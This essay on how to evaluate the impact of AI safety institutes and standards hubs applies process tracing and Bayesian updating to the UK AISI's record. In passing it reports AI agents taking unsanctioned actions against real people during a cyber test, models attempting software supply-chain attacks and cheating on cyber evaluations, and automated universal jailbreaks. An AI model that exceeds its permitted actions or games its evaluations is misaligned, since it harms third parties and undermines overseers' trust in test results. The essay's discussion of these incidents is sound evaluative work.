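A country has only one safety institute, so evaluators can't allocate it by lottery or compare cases on either side of a cutoff. They can instead pick one achievement credited to the institute, such as getting a developer to fix a weakness in its model, and investigate that claim much as a detective would.

### Why not build a comparison country?

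Economists sometimes study a single country by building a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries that is chosen to match it closely before a policy began. Suppose a country introduces a sugar tax, and for the previous fifteen years its soft drink sales had tracked an average weighted 50% to one neighbour, 30% to another and 20% to a third. If sales three years after the tax are 90 litres a person in the synthetic control and 81 in the country itself, the estimated effect is a fall of 9 litres a person.

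Synthetic control, which compares a country with a weighted blend of other countries, works badly for safety institutes. No country has fifteen years of figures on AI misuse for a blend to match. The countries most like Britain set up institutes at about the same time, so they would have to be left out, and a blend of the rest would match Britain poorly. The institutes also share findings, and a fix that AISI prompts reaches every country that uses the model. Britain and the blend would therefore improve equally, and the estimated effect would be zero even if AISI's work had helped.

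### Contribution analysis

The evaluation specialist John Mayne developed contribution analysis for programmes that are one cause among several. Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, set out six steps. For an institute that hopes to make AI models harder to misuse, they might look like this:

1. **Set the question.** The evaluator asks whether the institute's reports helped to close weaknesses, decides how confident the answer needs to be, and checks that an institute of this size could plausibly have had such an effect.
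2. **Write out the theory of change.** This includes the assumptions and risks at each step, and other influences such as the developer's own security team.
3. **Gather the evidence that already exists** on each step and on the other influences.
4. **Write the contribution story and attack it.** The evaluator may find good evidence that reports reached developers but little that anyone acted on them.
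5. **Collect new evidence** where the story is weakest.
6. **Revise the story,** and return to step 5 if the evidence is still weak.

According to Befani and Mayne, an evaluator can conclude that the programme made a difference if the theory is plausible, staff carried out the activities as planned, evidence confirms each step, and the evaluator has accounted for other influences. The third condition is vague. Itad (2019), an aid evaluation consultancy, notes that contribution analyses often fail to establish how strong the causal links are. It cites critics who say that evaluators write these links down as assumptions and then don't test them.

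### Four kinds of clue

Evaluators can test for an effect with process tracing, which political scientists used to explain single historical events before aid evaluators took it up. The evaluator writes out each step by which the institute is supposed to have had its effect, works out what evidence each step would have left, and looks for it. A few revealing pieces of evidence can be more useful than many vague interviews.

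Suppose an institute claims that a developer closed a gap in its safeguards because of the institute's report. Process tracers sort the possible evidence into four kinds:

- A **straw in the wind** is weak evidence either way. The company's spokesman thanks the institute in a speech, which he might have done out of politeness.
- A **hoop test** is one that a true claim should pass. The report must have reached the developer before engineers began the fix. If it arrived afterwards, the claim is in serious trouble, but arriving first proves little.
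- A **smoking gun** strongly supports the claim if it turns up, but its absence does much less damage. The engineers' work ticket for the fix might quote the report. Busy engineers don't always record where an idea came from, so a ticket without the quotation wouldn't sink the claim.
- A **doubly decisive** test does both jobs. The developer might keep a complete log that always records who first raised each weakness.

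The strength of a piece of evidence depends on what else could explain it. For example, identical wording in two documents strongly suggests that one drew on the other if nobody else had used that wording, but not if both authors copied a third document.

### Putting numbers on the clues

Real evidence often falls between these four labels. Barbara Befani, who has done much to bring these methods into aid evaluation, recommends adding Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The evaluator needs three numbers: the confidence in the claim beforehand (the "prior"), and the chances of finding the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false.

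Take the work ticket. The evaluator starts at 50% and judges that a ticket would quote the report 60% of the time if the report had prompted the fix, and 5% of the time if it hadn't. Imagine 200 such cases, half of them true. The quotation would turn up in 60 of the 100 true cases and 5 of the 100 false ones, so 60 of the 65 cases with a quotation are true. Finding it should raise the evaluator's confidence to 92%. As a formula:

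(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.92

The table gives examples of all four tests, starting from 50% each time.

| Test | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | If the claim is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop test | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

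Intuition is a poor substitute for calculating probabilities. Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, describes an experiment with two bags of balls, one with 700 red and 300 blue, the other with 300 red and 700 blue. People picked a bag without knowing which it was and drew 12 balls, putting each one back. Those who drew eight red and four blue estimated, on average, a 70% chance that they had the mostly red bag, but the correct figure is 97%.

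Weak clues can therefore add up to more than people expect. Six straws like the one in the table, all pointing the same way, raise confidence from 50% to 92%, and ten raise it to 98%. This holds only if the clues are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the claim was true, finding one clue wouldn't change how likely we were to find the others.

### When the clues are related

Suppose five employees of the developer say that the institute's report led to the fix. The evaluator thinks each would say this 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it weren't. If the five accounts were independent, they would raise the evaluator's confidence in the claim from 50% to 97%.

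But the five interviewees share an office and discussed the evaluation over lunch. Once the first has credited the institute, the evaluator might expect each of the others to do so 95% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false. The first interview then raises confidence in the claim to 67%, and the other four together raise it only to 71%. Treating the interviews as independent would put the chance of being wrong at 3% instead of 29%.

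Evidence from documents can be related too. Befani's *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (2020) uses an invented organisation that claims to have influenced another body's strategy. The evaluator finds that the two bodies' documents broadly agree (95% likely if the claim is true, 50% if not), that they share identical passages (50% and 5%), and that the organisation had let the other body see confidential drafts (70% and 15%). Taken separately, these findings would raise confidence in the claim from 50% to 66%, 91% and 82% respectively. Combining them as if they were independent raises it to 99%.

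Befani uses the multiplication for illustration and accepts that the findings are related. Documents that share long identical passages will almost certainly agree broadly too, so the broad agreement adds almost nothing once the evaluator has found the passages. She advises treating related items as a single piece of evidence and judging how likely the whole bundle would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Estimating each item's likelihood given the ones before it is correct in theory, but she has found it mostly impractical, partly because people's estimates change with the order in which they consider the items.

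### Gorilla permits in Uganda

In October 2014 the board of the Uganda Wildlife Authority agreed to double local communities' share of each mountain gorilla tourism permit, from $5 to $10. A network called the Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group had pressed for communities to get more. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation, wanted to know whether the network had made a difference. Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016) used the case in *Clearing the fog* to argue that evaluators of policy influence should test whether a clearly defined process took place instead of trying to measure a net effect.

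The evaluators began with two simple claims, that the network had influenced the decision and that it hadn't, and refined or rejected versions of these as they collected evidence. In IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017), Befani, who advised them on method, describes what they found. Communities were already pressing for more money, particularly because the permit fee had just gone up. One member of the network also belonged to the Wildlife Authority. The network's research had linked illegal activity in the park to local anger about how the money was shared, a finding that worried the authority.

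So the network wasn't the only cause, but it may have turned the communities' anger into a problem that the authority felt it had to solve. The overlapping membership gave the network an opportunity to influence the authority, but it is weaker evidence because it would have existed even if the authority had ignored the network.

The evaluators put numbers on their confidence in each part of the story and ended up only moderately confident in the whole claim. Their confidence was lowered by a few parts they weren't very sure of, because they couldn't reach people who might have supplied better evidence. Such doubts compound, so if a story needs four steps to be true and the evaluator is 80% sure of each, confidence in the whole story is only about 41%, assuming the steps are independent.

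IIED's *Influencing policy change in Uganda* reports that an internal IIED team did the evaluation, and that the report was an output of the wider Poverty and Conservation Learning Group. The network had also put the case forward as an example of good practice. The evaluators therefore had some reason to want a favourable verdict on a case chosen for its success, which makes their lukewarm verdict more believable than a glowing one would have been. But it doesn't show how often the network succeeds.

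### Following an idea from draft to draft

World Bank evaluators faced a similar problem when they wanted to know whether the ideas in a report by Bank staff on a borrowing country's problems had shaped that country's later reforms. The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation*, which doesn't name the country, shows how they coped when most of the best witnesses were unavailable.

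One suspected route of influence ran through a local think tank. Bank staff remembered meeting its people about once a month, but after several years they couldn't recall details. The think tank answered written questions briefly and vaguely, and the national officials never agreed to an interview.

The evaluators compared the think tank's earlier publications, successive drafts of the Bank's report, and the report that the think tank later wrote for the government, noting when each idea first appeared. Many ideas in the think tank's report were missing from its earlier work but appeared in the Bank's early drafts. This reversed an earlier impression that the think tank had mattered more than the Bank. The evaluators also found an official speech in which the head of state cited the Bank as a reason for changing policy. This was strong evidence because they hadn't expected a head of state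 to do it.

They began rather sceptical and concluded that the Bank had "very probably" had the influence they theorised, which means about 80% on their scale. If "rather sceptical" meant 30%, the evidence as a whole must have been about nine times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. That seems reasonable, but drafts only show when someone first wrote an idea down, and the think tank could have suggested some of the ideas to Bank staff in conversation before then.

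### Where do the probabilities come from?

The probabilities used in Bayesian process tracing usually come from the evaluator's judgement. The political scientist Sherry Zaks criticised the method on this and other grounds. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concluded that, as researchers currently practise it, the method introduces more bias than it corrects. Fairfield and colleagues (2021) defended it in *Understanding Bayesianism*, which tries to clear up confusions about, for example, how to handle more than two competing explanations. Zaks (2022), in *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, then asked whether the literature gives a reasonable scholar the tools to analyse even the simplest case rigorously.

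The best defence of using explicit probabilities is that an evaluator who writes "the evidence strongly suggests" has made the same judgements without showing them. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) treats probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief given limited information, and writing them down lets a critic see which one to dispute. If the developer's head of security says that its tickets quote outside reports as a courtesy about 30% of the time, the 5% in the earlier example becomes 30%, and the quotation raises confidence only to 67%.

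An evaluator can also use ranges of probabilities. If the chance of finding the evidence is 85–95% when the claim is true and 1–5% when it is false, confidence rises from 50% to somewhere between 94% and 99%. The prior should also be a range, because the result depends on it. After finding the quotation in the ticket, a sceptic who starts at 20% ends at 75%, while someone who starts at 50% ends at 92%.

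Calculating a probability is most useful when the evidence is mixed, but the result is then also most sensitive to the figures chosen. Using Befani's figures for the invented strategy, an evaluator who found identical passages but no broad agreement would end up back at 50%. With slightly different figures (30% and 10% for the passages, 97% and 40% for the agreement), the same findings give 13%. Befani presents this as a reason to calculate instead of just reporting "mixed evidence", but it is also a reason to distrust any verdict that changes this much when the inputs change a little.

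The chance of finding the evidence if the claim is false is the hardest to judge, because a claim can be false in many ways. Suppose the report didn't prompt the fix. If the developer's own team found the gap, there might be a 30% chance that the report still arrived before work on the fix began. If a routine update closed the gap by accident, that chance might be 80%. An evaluator who thinks the first explanation is 60% likely and the second 40% likely gets 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 50%, the figure in the table. Leaving out either explanation would change that figure.

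The World Bank's evaluators avoid most of this by recommending that final reports express probabilities in words, unless they can be meaningfully quantified. This seems sensible for the summary a minister reads, as long as critics can still see the working.

### Evaluators and witnesses who want a good result

An evaluator who hopes a claim is true may look only for supporting evidence, read ambiguous evidence generously, or forget a rival explanation. Bayes' theorem doesn't prevent this, but reviewers can check for signs of it. Befani advises them to be suspicious when an evaluator gives a low probability of finding the evidence both if the claim is true and if it is false. The low probability if it is false makes each discovery look impressive, and the low probability if it is true makes a failed search look harmless. Another warning sign is a list with several smoking guns and no hoop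 tests.

The evaluator can write down the tests and likelihoods before seeing the evidence, and ask a colleague to argue for the rival explanations. But neither precaution helps if an institution evaluates only its successes. *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2016) applied the method to a health campaign in Ghana. The evaluation specialist Rick Davies recommended the paper, then asked what happens to the claims that turn out to be unsupported. He also worried that lay readers who can't follow the method have to trust the evaluator, which the method was supposed to avoid.

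Witnesses are also biased, often without meaning to be. White points out in *Can we do small n impact evaluations?* that people credit change to someone's actions more readily than to circumstances, which exaggerates what programmes achieve. People also take credit for successes and blame others for failures. White's example is the World Bank's assessments of its lending for economic reform. When a country's economy did well, the Bank credited the policies, and when it did badly, the Bank blamed the government for not carrying out the reforms properly. An institute could likewise count every fix as its own success and every unfixed weakness as the developer's failure.

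Such testimony is weak evidence. If an institute's head of testing would credit its report 95% of the time when the report had mattered and 80% of the time when it hadn't, then by Bayes' theorem the testimony raises confidence that it mattered from 50% to only 54%. An admission against the witness's own interest is much stronger evidence. A developer's security chief might say "we had missed it" 30% of the time if that were true and 3% of the time if it were false, so hearing it would raise confidence from 50% to 91%.

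An evaluator should first ask "What led you to make this change?" and mention the institute only later. The evaluator should also interview colleagues separately, before they can agree on an account.

### Confidence in what?

IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* states that the method can't estimate the net effect of a programme. An evaluator could be 92% sure that a report prompted a fix that the developer would have made a week later anyway.

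The evaluator can partly overcome this by testing claims that specify different sizes of effect. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the report brought the fix forward by at least 30 days, and 20% likely that it did so by at least 180. Assuming the report never delayed a fix, the average gain is at least 51 days, because there is a 20% chance of at least 180 days and a further 50% chance of at least 30 (0.2 × 180 + 0.5 × 30). This rough figure relies on judgement, but it is more useful to a funder than "92% confident of a contribution".

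### A template for a safety institute

"The institute has made AI safer" can't fail any test. A testable claim names a developer, a change and a date, and says what would have happened otherwise. For example: *the developer closed this gap in June because the institute reported it on 3 May, and without the report the gap would have stayed open for at least 90 more days.*

| Explanation | What the evaluator should find if it is true | What would be hard to explain any other way |
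|---|---|---|
| The institute's report prompted the fix | The developer received the report before work began | The work ticket quotes the report, or the fix blocks the institute's exact method but not close variants |
| The developer's own testers had already found the gap | An internal record from before 3 May | A fix already scheduled before 3 May |
| The testers had found it, but the report made it urgent | An earlier record with a low priority | A higher priority within days of the report, with the report given as the reason |
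| Someone else reported it | A message from another institute, a customer or a researcher before work began | A reward paid to an outside researcher for finding this gap |
| A routine update closed it by accident | No ticket that mentions the gap | Unrelated weaknesses that disappeared in the same update |
| A law, a customer or bad publicity forced the change | A demand that predates the work | A contract or regulator's letter that sets the deadline for the fix |

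If a fix blocks only the exact method the institute used, that is good evidence that the institute's report prompted it. Such a fix protects poorly, though, because an attacker can use a variant. The evaluator should judge whether the fix works separately from whether the report prompted it.

The claim about 90 days needs its own evidence. The evaluator could check how long similar gaps stayed open when nobody outside the developer had reported them. The claim is plausible if most lasted four months or more, but not if the developer's own testers usually caught them within two weeks.

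To trace the effect of advice to ministers, the evaluator should first identify the decision and the sentence in the institute's briefing that is supposed to have influenced it. The evaluator can then follow the idea through successive government drafts, as the World Bank's evaluators did, and check whether it had already appeared in another adviser's paper.

Other people hold almost all of this evidence, so an institute without legal powers would have to negotiate access in advance. For instance, its testing agreement could let an independent evaluator see the tickets for any weakness the institute reports.

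The evaluator should also pick the cases at random, so that the institute can't choose which ones the public hears about. Suppose the institute sent developers 40 reports last year, and the evaluator draws eight and keeps any that led to nothing. If the evaluator's confidence that each report prompted a fix is 92%, 92%, 70%, 66%, 50%, 30%, 9% and 9%, those figures add up to about 4.2, so the best estimate is that roughly four of the eight led to a fix. With only eight cases, any estimate for the other 32 has a wide margin of error.

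## What does the record of the safety institutes show?

The UK's AI Security Institute has the longest public record of any safety institute. Most of it consists of outputs, and the few outcomes are known mainly because a company or official chose to mention them.

### What the British government reports

The main official account of AISI's results is the annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) credits AISI with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models, growing to over 100 technical staff, securing access agreements with the major developers and publishing its first report on AI trends. It calls Inspect, AISI's free testing software, an international reference point. Only the claim about Inspect describes what people outside AISI do, and DSIT gives no figure for it.

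DSIT lists AISI's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust". Its only key indicator for this outcome is the percentage of adults who say they encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online in a four-week period. This percentage would fall if social networks removed more abuse, even without AISI's help, but it wouldn't change if AISI helped to prevent a biological attack. DSIT says it is updating its indicators, but none of the current ones measures AISI's work.

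DSIT also draws a doubtful conclusion from a single year's results. It reports that its principal risks did not materialise and that this "largely reflects the effective application of mitigations and governance". Its register ended the year with ten principal risks, such as the failure of a research university or a long outage of public websites, and none was specifically about advanced AI. If each of ten independent risks had a 10% chance of happening in a year, whatever DSIT did, none would happen in about 35% of years (0.9¹⁰), so one year without any of them is weak evidence that the precautions worked.

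### Who has checked?

The National Audit Office audits DSIT's accounts, which shows whether the department recorded its spending properly but not whether the spending did any good. Neither the audit office nor an outside evaluator appears to have published a study of AISI's effects. The same seems to be true of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Unpublished studies may exist, like Coefficient Giving's private investigations of MATS. In November 2026, a group of MPs including Liam Byrne published a broader report on AI safety.

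In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later described how it had tightened the security of its tests, and published an analysis of why one model, Mythos 5, had tried to attack the supply chain that delivers software to users. The account is believable because AISI had little reason to invent an incident that reflects badly on it, but other incidents may have gone unnoticed. An evaluation should subtract this kind of harm from the benefits of testing dangerous models.

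### Did developers fix what the institutes found?

The best public evidence for any safety institute comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published in September 2025 of their work with AISI and CAISI. OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. It also said that AISI had sent more than a dozen reports on safeguards against biological misuse, some of which had led to fixes. Anthropic said that one method of attack had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than just block that method.

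The timing of the one-day fix is strong evidence that the report prompted it. If a fix had been coming anyway and was equally likely to arrive on any of the next 60 working days, the chance of its arriving on the first would be about 1.7%. If the report prompted the fix, the chance of such a fast response might be 40%. An evaluator who was 50% confident that the report prompted the fix before considering the timing would then be 96% confident.

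The evidence about AISI's own reports is weaker. "Some" of a dozen reports could mean three or ten, and a company that chooses what to publish is unlikely to dwell on reports it ignored. Praising government testers may also help a company that wants to avoid regulation. But a company has little to gain from inventing weaknesses in its own product.

Testers could still get past safeguards after the fixes. In February 2026, five months after the companies' accounts, AISI announced an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks", single methods that get past a model's safeguards for many different requests. It worked against the best-defended systems. This doesn't show that the earlier fixes were useless, since AISI's testers may have improved faster than the safeguards. But the number of fixes doesn't show whether a model has become hard to misuse.

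The strongest alternative explanation is that the developers' own staff or hired testers would soon have found the same weaknesses. The companies' accounts do not rule this out, even for the one-day fix.

### Did a cyber test change official advice?

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building the network with a security firm, SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, this one had no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

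Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 78% on this network. The result is much weaker evidence about real companies, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended.

On the same day, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on cyber defence, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and asked them to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

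Some of this clearly came from AISI. The NCSC expects freely downloadable models to reach a comparable level during 2027, because AISI found that such models trail the leaders by a few months. An evaluator can therefore trace this figure from AISI's research into official advice, much as the World Bank's evaluators traced ideas from draft to draft.

The NCSC acknowledged that the advice itself was not new, and the agency had been moving in this direction for months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the NCSC's parent agency, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. In September, a senior NCSC official said that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within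 two years.

The NCSC could also have learned of the models' abilities elsewhere. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met its "Critical" cyber rating, which covers models that can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found that the model solved 63% of its easy challenges and 39% of its hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

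Irregular's results make AISI's finding less necessary but more credible. The added credibility matters because influence is only useful if the finding is right, and AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI's test most plausibly gave the NCSC a vivid reason to repeat its advice more urgently, and a date to attach to it. It remains unclear whether any organisation now patches faster, but the NCSC could begin to find out by scanning internet-facing systems before and after such announcements.

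*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, also cites AISI's evaluations to explain why officials tested advanced models as a tool for cyber defence. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilots helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. That is a substantial result, but a citation written afterwards is only weak evidence that AISI's evaluations led to the pilots. Officials might have run them anyway, relying on the developers' own claims.

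### Did the letter change the Prime Minister's policy?

de Zoete and Burnikell dated their letter to the Prime Minister Sunday 29 November 2026. The next day Andy Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs, including the warning that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He then set out four principles: people should control AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how well developers manage those risks, and AI should be a force for good. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), officials also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham will chair.

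The letter came a day before the announcement, so the claim passes a hoop test. But a government is unlikely to design a Cabinet committee and agree four principles in a day. The timing suggests that Burnham had largely made his decision already, and that his office expected the letter and may have asked for it as support.

Other influences had been building for months. The transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Byrne says the MPs' report, published a fortnight before the hearing, had already set out many of the same principles. Burnham also told the committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human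 control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, and that the Bank of England had flagged risks from advanced AI the week before.

Burnham said that his intervention came from talks with the companies, from AISI and from other leaders. This fits AISI being a contributory cause, meaning one necessary part of a package, but a prime minister would also say it out of politeness. Suppose that Burnham would quote the letter 80% of the time if AISI's advice had changed his policy, and 50% of the time if he only wanted an authority to support it. If we were 50% confident beforehand that AISI changed the policy, the quotation should raise our confidence to only 62%.

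An evaluator could learn more by comparing documents. On 12 October AISI published its view of the safety practices that AI developers most urgently needed. At the hearing, Burnham raised the idea of placing independent experts inside AI companies. If that idea appeared in AISI's publication or its private briefings before it appeared in the MPs' report, AISI would deserve more of the credit, though the letter might still deserve very little.

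### Did others adopt AISI's software and copy its model?

AISI made Inspect freely available in April 2024 and added dozens of ready-made tests that November. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. This claim is easier to check than the others because much of the evidence is public. An evaluator can search published code for projects that depend on Inspect and count the research papers that mention it.

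Without Inspect, these testers might have found or written something similar. Suppose 60 organisations use Inspect and each saved three months of an engineer's time, or 15 years in total. If half would otherwise have used an equally good free tool, the saving falls to 7.5 years. Shared software can also let one institute repeat another's test exactly, a benefit not included in the time saved.

The usual evidence that other countries copied AISI is the number of similar organisations abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that these now exist in ten other countries, often with British help. But governments were all responding to the same rapid progress in AI, and many attended the same summits, so they might have created institutes without Britain's example. The United States announced its institute in the same week as Britain, too early to have copied a working model. Some partners aren't copies,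 such as AISI's French partner in early 2024, Inria, a computer science institute decades older than AISI.

Better evidence of copying would be a founding document that British officials helped to write, or a new institute that adopted an unusual British choice, such as hiring technical staff outside normal civil service procedures. An evaluator would also need to check that the new bodies do similar work, because governments can easily copy an institution's form without its function. CAISI, the American institute, passes that check. It and AISI jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. But copies can drift away from the original. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, and the international network of safety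 institutes has since become a network for "measurement, evaluation and science".

The table grades the public evidence for each claim and names the document most likely to settle it.

| Claim | Public evidence | Missing document |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fixed weaknesses that an institute found | Strong that some fixes followed reports; weak on how many, and on how much sooner they came | Developers' logs of who first raised each weakness, and when |
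| AISI's cyber test changed official advice | Strong on timing and on the 2027 forecast; weak on the advice itself | The NCSC's draft advice from before the test |
| AISI changed the Prime Minister's policy | Weak for the letter; moderate for AISI's earlier advice | The first dated draft of the four principles, and any request for the letter |
| Inspect became common | Fairly strong that others use it; weak on what they gained | A survey of what users had before and would have used instead |
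| Other countries copied AISI | Moderate for British help; weak on whether they would have acted anyway | Other governments' internal papers proposing their institutes |

### The argument over voluntary access

AISI briefly lost its voluntary access to new models in autumn 2026. In September the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was testing the latest models "following work with" developers and the US government.

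According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about five days later. If the seventeen-day hold had covered those weeks, AISI could not have tested the model before its release.

In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. One argument against relying on goodwill is that a company, or its government, can end the arrangement at any time. Another is that the developers most in need of outside testing may be the least willing to accept it. Testers who fear losing access may also soften their criticism.

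The evidence on the last point slightly favours AISI. On 28 September, during the White House's hold, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI still gave AISI early access to its next model six weeks later. AISI can therefore publish an unwelcome finding and keep its access, though this case doesn't show what it may have decided not to publish.

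Cavanaugh and Camilleri defend the institute's record as "highly effective" and credit the institute with recruiting technical experts into government for less than companies would pay them. Burnham told MPs that it was "a global asset". Voluntary access may also produce better tests than a legal duty would. AISI received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off, whereas a company that cooperated only because the law required it might provide the minimum.

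An evaluator could test that last argument by comparing AISI with the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers. The comparison could cover how many days before release each body sees a model and whether it gets a version without safeguards. If AISI does as well as the AI Office over the next two years, its lack of powers will look less serious.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri nonetheless think AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to support British firms that check AI systems for customers, and to lead research on hard problems such as verifying what developers claim about their models. They also warn it against becoming a research funder, although a programme it runs announced 60 alignment research grants in February 2026, with total funding of £27 million. Burnham's November announcement left access voluntary, since he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help.

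The debate affects how to judge AISI in future. The number of models AISI tests could fall without the institute doing any worse, if it moves towards helping private testers or if the White House imposes another hold. Evaluators should therefore agree with ministers on what AISI is for before choosing what to measure.

An evaluator could treat the hold as a small natural experiment, comparing the weaknesses found after release in models that went without a British test because of it with those found in models that AISI had tested. The hold lasted seventeen days, so there would be very few untested models to compare. American agencies were also reviewing some of them, so the comparison would show only what a second tester adds.

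### What secrecy hides

An institute that depends on developers' goodwill can hardly demand that they open their internal records to a third party. Even evaluators a company invites in may be unable to publish what they see. At the November hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

National security also limits what the institutes publish. A detailed account of how testers got past a biological safeguard could help an attacker, and officials keep much of their advice to ministers private. These are good reasons for secrecy, but they make successes more likely than failures to appear in the public record.

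Secrecy also makes it hard to disprove a claim. Suppose an institute says a report led to a fix, and only 10% of such fixes leave a public trace. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident in the claim and finds nothing in public sources should still be 47% confident. If the evaluator could read the developer's records, where 95% of real fixes would leave a trace, finding nothing would cut confidence to 5%.

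Some secrecy is unnecessary. Without naming a company or describing an attack, AISI could publish how many weaknesses it reported in a year, how many the developers fixed within 90 days and how many reappeared in the next model. The government said in October that it would also consider how organisations should report near misses involving AI, which could give evaluators some of the data they lack.

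For the rest, Britain could use evaluators with security clearance. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already examines the intelligence agencies by reading secret material and publishing reports with sensitive passages removed. A similar reviewer could read the files on a random sample of AISI's cases. But the reviewer would probably not see the results of American agencies' own tests, and so might credit AISI with finding a weakness that CAISI had reported first.

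## How do you tell whether a standards hub has changed practice?

Published standards are easier to study than secret tests because anyone can buy and read them. It is much harder to find out whether a standard has changed how a firm works, or whether a standards hub contributed to that change.

### From a proposal to a firm's habits

An international standard usually starts as a proposal from a national body, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). If enough other countries' bodies vote for it, a committee of experts from industry, government and universities writes drafts, and national bodies comment and vote on them until the committee can publish.

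A firm then adopts the standard by changing how it works, such as by testing a recruitment tool for bias before every update. It may pay an outside certifier to confirm this. A customer may write the standard into a contract, and a law may refer to it. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, which gives many firms a reason to adopt it at once. These later steps can happen in any order, and many standards never reach certification or the law.

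Each stage can take years. Developing a standard takes two to five years, according to Leech, Ferris and Scott's *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (2018). The European average is six, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the European Commission wants to cut it to four. Adoption can take even longer. The US standards agency, NIST, published its Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a method of scrambling data, in 2001, but the private organisations that Leech and colleagues surveyed first used it in 2010, on average.

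Certifiers also need time to prepare. In July 2024 UKAS, the body that accredits British certifiers, was still working out how to accredit them to check firms' management of AI. In January 2026 it gave BSI what BMTA, a trade association for testing laboratories, calls the world's first accreditation for AI certification.

| Stage | How long it can take | What a hub can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, committee and publication | Two to six years | Find gaps, train new experts, tell people when a draft is open for comment |
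| Adoption | About nine years on average for AES | Help firms find a suitable standard and apply it |
| Certification | At least 18 months to accredit a British certifier for AI | Bring certifiers together to agree how to check a new standard |
| Citation in law or contracts | Varies; some EU rules have had to wait for standards | Brief regulators on what each standard covers |

An evaluator who judged AES by its private users in 2004 would have found few of them and might have called it a failure.

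### What the UK's hub reports

The AI Standards Hub received about £1.3 million from the government for its pilot, which ran from October 2022 to March 2023. By the end, its database listed 346 standards and users had made more than 6,000 searches. It had 869 user accounts, and about 800 people had attended its 13 events live. These figures describe the Hub's services and how much people used them.

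The only published evaluation appears to be *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), which the consultancy Oxford Information Labs wrote for DSIT. It calls the pilot "extremely successful", but the evidence is weak. DSIT, which had paid for the Hub, ran the user survey and interviews itself. Only 29 people answered the survey, about 3% of account holders, and there was no comparison group.

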